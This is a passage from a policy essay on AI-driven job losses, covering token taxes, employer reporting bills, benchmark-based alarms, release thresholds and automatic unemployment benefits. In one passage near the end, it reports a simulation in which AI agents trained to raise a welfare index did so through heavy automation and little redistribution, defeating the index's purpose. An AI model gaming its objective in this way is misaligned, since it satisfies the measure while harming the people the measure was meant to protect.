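Only a very large shock would push unemployment to the higher levels. The US labour force is about 170 million people, so a rise in unemployment from 5% to 10% would put 8.5 million more people out of work at the same time. That is about three and a half times the 2.4 million displaced workers whose lost earnings would count as severe harm under OpenAI's definition. A half-point rise would put only 850,000 more people out of work.

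### Taxes on AI use

Bores would pay for his dividend partly with a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Revenue from the tax would grow as businesses used more AI. Anthropic lists a similar tax among those that might become necessary at the highest level of unemployment, but isn't ready to advocate it. Wyden has proposed a tax on data centres, also to help displaced workers.

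A modest tax on AI use wouldn't replace much lost income. In the earlier example, an employer replaces a bookkeeper earning $60,000 a year with AI that costs $5,000 a year. A 5% tax on the AI raises $250 a year, while her job brought in about $9,200 in payroll taxes alone. The employer's higher profits would bring in some corporation tax, but less if competition forced it to cut prices.

Bores also wants the government to hold warrants in the leading AI companies. A warrant is a right to buy shares at a fixed price. If a share costs $100 today and the fixed price is $500, the warrant pays nothing unless the share rises above $500, and at $800 it is worth $300. The public would therefore gain most if these companies became enormously valuable, which Bores expects to happen if they succeed in replacing human labour. But competition could make AI so cheap that developers earned little even as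 employers replaced many workers. The warrants could then be worthless when people needed the money.

The OpenAI Foundation's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* suggests studying tax rates and dividend formulas that adapt to conditions. This would avoid guessing the right rate now, but someone would still have to decide which conditions should trigger a change.

### Asking employers which jobs AI took

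Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner want better information before anyone decides on a response. The U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), their bill, would require listed companies and federal agencies to report four numbers every quarter:

- people they laid off substantially because AI replaced their work
- people they hired because of AI
- posts they decided not to refill because of AI
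- people they were retraining because of AI.

Under the bill, the Labor Department would publish the results within 60 days of the end of the quarter and could extend the requirement to large private companies. According to Senator Warner's office (2025), Hawley cited predictions of 10% to 20% unemployment within five years and argued that Americans need an accurate picture of what is happening. The bill went to a Senate committee in November 2025, and members of both parties introduced a version in the House in June 2026.

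Counting unfilled posts improves on counting layoffs, because much of the decline among young workers came from reduced hiring. But the bill counts a post only if somebody held it during the previous quarter. A growing company that uses AI instead of hiring 200 graduates for new posts would not have to report those jobs.

Employers may also answer dishonestly. Since 2025, New York has asked them whether AI contributed to a mass layoff. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that no employer said yes in the following year. Yet employers across the country blamed AI for 142,393 job cuts in the first 11 months of 2026. New York has about 6% of American jobs, so its proportional share would be around 8,500. Some of those cuts would have been too small to require a notice, but it is hard to believe that AI contributed to none of the layoffs that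 did require one. Companies seem more willing to mention AI to investors than to a labour department.

Other states are trying similar rules. Connecticut's took effect in October 2026, and California's takes effect in July 2027. California will also publish a quarterly summary of jobs lost to technology. In late August 2026, supporters were still urging New York's governor to sign a broader bill that would require private employers to report how AI affects their workforce (New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026)).

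GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* reviewed six federal bills and questioned whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. A manager who cut ten jobs after sales fell and the company adopted a chatbot may not know how many of the cuts the chatbot caused. Another Warner bill, the Workforce Transparency Act, is voluntary and in committee, according to American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker*.

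Nextgov's *AI’s impact on US workforce receives renewed legislative scrutiny* (2025) describes legislation to fund benchmarks of AI's ability to automate tasks, mainly to improve forecasts of AI's effects on workers. The legislation would also give the National Science Foundation $6 million to award prizes for accurate short-term forecasts. The prizes would be an inexpensive way to find out which measures are reliable.

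### What developers might have to do

Anthropic supports requiring AI developers, including itself, to report how customers use their models and how that use affects workers. It also wants a small government unit to watch for early signals that should trigger a response. Other proposals are voluntary. For example, the Job Impact Assessment in Brookings' *Unleashing possibilities, ignoring risks* helps anyone look for signs that an AI system will harm workers.

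In a severe shock, with unemployment at about 10%, Anthropic would go further and back rules and incentives for firms to "manage the pace of displacement". No major developer has come closer to accepting a slowdown for economic reasons. It is unclear whether the rules would limit what developers sell or how quickly employers cut staff. Anthropic insists that the rules apply to everyone, because of the same collective action problem it cites in its safety policy.

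However, the economic brake isn't part of Anthropic's safety framework. The company's *Policy on the AI Exponential* covers government power to block dangerous releases in one proposal and the effects on workers in another.

Nobody prominent appears to have proposed an economic threshold in a developer's safety framework, or a duty to give notice of a release because of its effect on jobs. Kandasamy (2026), in *The Human Utility Factor*, surveyed 32 laws, standards and company policies and found that none set a quantitative limit on displacement. A minority of safety frameworks do go beyond weapons and hacking to cover harms such as large-scale discrimination and child sexual exploitation, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

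Kandasamy, an independent researcher, proposes an index that multiplies scores for people's agency, wellbeing and economic stability, so a very low score on any one greatly lowers the total. Kandasamy uses the index to derive limits on how far automation should go at a given level of redistribution and employment, and would add these limits to the EU's AI Act. They would apply to a whole economy, so a developer couldn't use them to decide whether to release a particular model.

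*A proposal to prevent job losses from AGI*, a post on the personal blog Inverted Passion, comes closest to proposing a threshold that halts release. Under the proposal, governments would test models on the range of human mental abilities and ban the deployment of any that scored too high. It would still allow research on general AI and the use of narrow systems for medical research. The post compares the rule to pollution standards for cars.

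### Three alarms, tested on past declines

Politicians and companies would mostly wait for the labour market to move, while a task-level measure might move first. The following comparison is an illustration, with three invented alarms set at round numbers:

- the best model on GDPval reaches a 50% win-or-tie rate
- the best system on the Remote Labor Index reaches a 10% automation rate
- any occupation with at least a million US workers reaches 50% observed exposure.

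The best GDPval score was 47.6% in September 2025 and 74% by February 2026, so the first alarm sounded between those dates. The Remote Labor Index passed 10% between October 2025 and July 2026. Observed exposure set off its alarm on the day Anthropic published it, in March 2026, because customer service representatives were already well above 50%. (Programmers scored higher, but there are only about 120,000 of them in the United States.)

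The table shows the number of months from each of three declines to the latest date each alarm could have sounded. By February 2024, freelance writing postings had fallen by a third. Call-centre employment peaked in December 2023. Sometime in 2024, the fall in young people's employment in exposed occupations became detectable after allowing for other factors.

| Alarm | Latest date | Months after freelance writing fell | Months after call centres peaked | Months after young workers' decline became detectable |
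|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval, 50% | February 2026 | 24 | 26 | 14–25 |
| Observed exposure, 50% | March 2026 | 25 | 27 | 15–26 |
| Remote Labor Index, 10% | July 2026 | 29 | 31 | 19–30 |

If AI caused these declines, every alarm was late. Using the earliest possible dates would move GDPval's alarm five months earlier and the Remote Labor Index's nine months earlier, but every alarm would still be late.

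Publishing GDPval sooner wouldn't have helped either. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored about 12%. Without hindsight, nobody had a good reason to set the alarm level at 12%, because trying a model with that score first would have slowed an expert down. Observed exposure might have done better if Anthropic had calculated it in 2023, but the published score uses records from 2025.

The Remote Labor Index is also imprecise. Opus 4.8 passed 20 of 240 projects, or 8.3%, which is compatible with a true rate between about 5.5% and 12.5%. Its true rate may therefore already have reached the trigger level.

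If interest rates, over-hiring or something about recent graduates caused the declines, the alarms weren't late, but none has given a correct warning either. The GDPval alarm would be the worst false alarm, because it covers 44 occupations at once and total employment in the most exposed group has grown. The observed exposure alarm is more likely to be right about customer service, since call centres in middle-income countries shrank while other office work there grew. The Remote Labor Index alarm mostly concerns video, design and similar work, and is too recent to judge.

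The timing could easily mislead officials. All three alarms would have sounded when young people's employment in exposed jobs was already falling, so the fall would have seemed to confirm them whether or not AI caused it. A fairer test would have each alarm predict displacement within two years and count only job losses that began after the alarm. Researchers could then judge all three by July 2028.

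### A threshold that halts release

A developer can test a model before selling it, so a halt could in principle prevent displacement that other policies only compensate for. But a halt at 50% on GDPval would have come too late for freelance writers and call-centre staff, and it would have left every older model on sale. The blog's test of general ability has the same weakness, because employers can stop commissioning product descriptions before a model has the full range of human abilities.

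A halt would also give developers a strong reason to game the test. On the Remote Labor Index, an AI system's score depends partly on the budget and software it is given, so a developer could stay below 10% by testing with a one-hour limit and a budget of a few dollars. Independent testers with generous budgets would make that harder. Developers could also stop publishing results. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra without a GDPval score, even though no penalty depended on the score.

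If a single company halts, its competitors could carry on. A government could impose the same rule on every company, as Anthropic wants for severe disruption. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reports that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for tools to slow AI if necessary. Even with such a rule, employers abroad could use models it doesn't cover, and they might sell to American customers.

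Stopping at a GDPval score of 50% would forgo large time savings. Under OpenAI's formula for an expert who tries the model first and checks its work, a typical task takes about 315 minutes with a model that scores 50% and 175 minutes with one that scores 84.9%. The difference of 140 minutes is about a third of the time a professional needs alone. The halt would protect those same minutes of work, so most of the benefit to workers would come directly out of the benefit to customers.

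It would be a mistake to accept such losses in response to an alarm as unreliable as any of these three. A halt makes more sense as a way to prevent the permanent loss of people's economic and political influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear, because money paid afterwards might not restore it. But a score of 50% on office assignments is poor evidence that people are about to lose that influence.

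### A threshold that triggers a report

A rule could instead require a developer whose model crosses a set score to tell the labour department, 90 days before release, which occupations it expects the model to affect, and to publish how customers use the model after release. Ninety days would be better suited to a quick response, such as extending unemployment benefits, than to retraining, though employers also take time to adopt a model, which would give the department some extra time.

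Developers would have less reason to cheat, since crossing the threshold wouldn't stop a sale. The information would also be easier to check than an employer's reasons for a layoff, because outside testers can rerun a benchmark. Usage data would still need an outside audit, because the developer decides what counts as automation.

The main danger is that everyone will fill in a form that nobody reads. One employment lawyer told Giella that without clear guidance, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". A law could reduce this risk by requiring the labour department to publish a reply, including a dated forecast for the occupations concerned. Even if false alarms were frequent, people could then use the record of them to choose better thresholds.

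Competitors who ignored the duty would gain little, though they would leave gaps in the data. The developer that complied would mostly lose some secrecy about its plans, and confidential notice would limit that loss. Customers would wait at most 90 days for a new model, and not at all if the developer gave notice while it was still running safety tests. Measures that are informative but don't yet predict job losses are much better used to trigger this duty than to trigger a halt.

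### A threshold that binds governments

More than 200 economists argued in July 2026 that governments should prepare before disruption arrives. "We cannot improvise our strategy and institutions in the middle of the transformation", they wrote, according to Human Resources Director's *More than 200 economists call for urgent AI workforce policies* (2026). Governments could, for example, prepare automatic benefits.

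A benefit can rely on the monthly unemployment rate instead of a leading indicator, because it only has to start soon after people lose their income. The cause of the job loss matters little, since someone who lost her job because interest rates rose needs the money as much as someone who lost hers to an AI system. Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* therefore favours programmes for all unemployed workers, including those who can't prove that AI took their jobs. OpenAI's idea of a trigger based on AI-related displacement would bring back the problem of determining which job losses AI caused.

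The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* adds that governments might help the wrong people if they pick occupations in advance. A retraining subsidy for radiologists after Hinton's warning would have gone to a profession that was short of staff.

False alarms cost fairly little under this design. Based on the figures published at the time, national unemployment met the half-point condition in summer 2024, but no recession followed. If Bennet's proposal had been law, the government would have paid up to 13 more weeks of benefits, but only to people still out of work.

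The trigger level matters, however. If AI raised unemployment by 0.4 points a year, the half-point condition would never be met, and an economy that started at 4% would take nearly four years to reach 5.5%. Anthropic's 10% trigger would come much too late for many people. An unemployment trigger can also miss graduates who take badly paid work and people who give up looking, and it can end benefits when people leave the labour force. A government could add a trigger based on falling employment among people in their twenties. Benefits would go to anyone unemployed, so the policy wouldn't depend on choosing the right occupations.

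Companies would find it hard to manipulate the unemployment rate, but more complicated indices carry other risks. In Kandasamy's simulation, AI agents trained to raise the welfare index did so with a lot of automation and little redistribution, which defeated the index's purpose. Kandasamy concludes that redistribution needs a separate minimum. Politicians could also repeal any trigger once it required spending, though they would have to do so openly.

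This design works regardless of which developer made the AI or whether rival developers held back, and it preserves the gains from the technology. Taxpayers pay for it. Generous benefits might discourage some people from looking for work, but *Resilient by Design* (Marinescu, 2025) finds that such effects are generally limited and matter less if jobs become permanently scarce.

A permanent shortage of jobs would need a different response from a temporary shock. Thirteen extra weeks of benefits help someone whose old occupation will start hiring again, but not a translator whose customers have switched to a free app. Wyden's bill would offer income support for up to two years while workers retrained, according to Blake. That could support workers through a long course, but only if the right courses existed. Governments would have to start planning them before unemployment rose, so they would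 need early notice about particular occupations, which a reporting threshold could provide.
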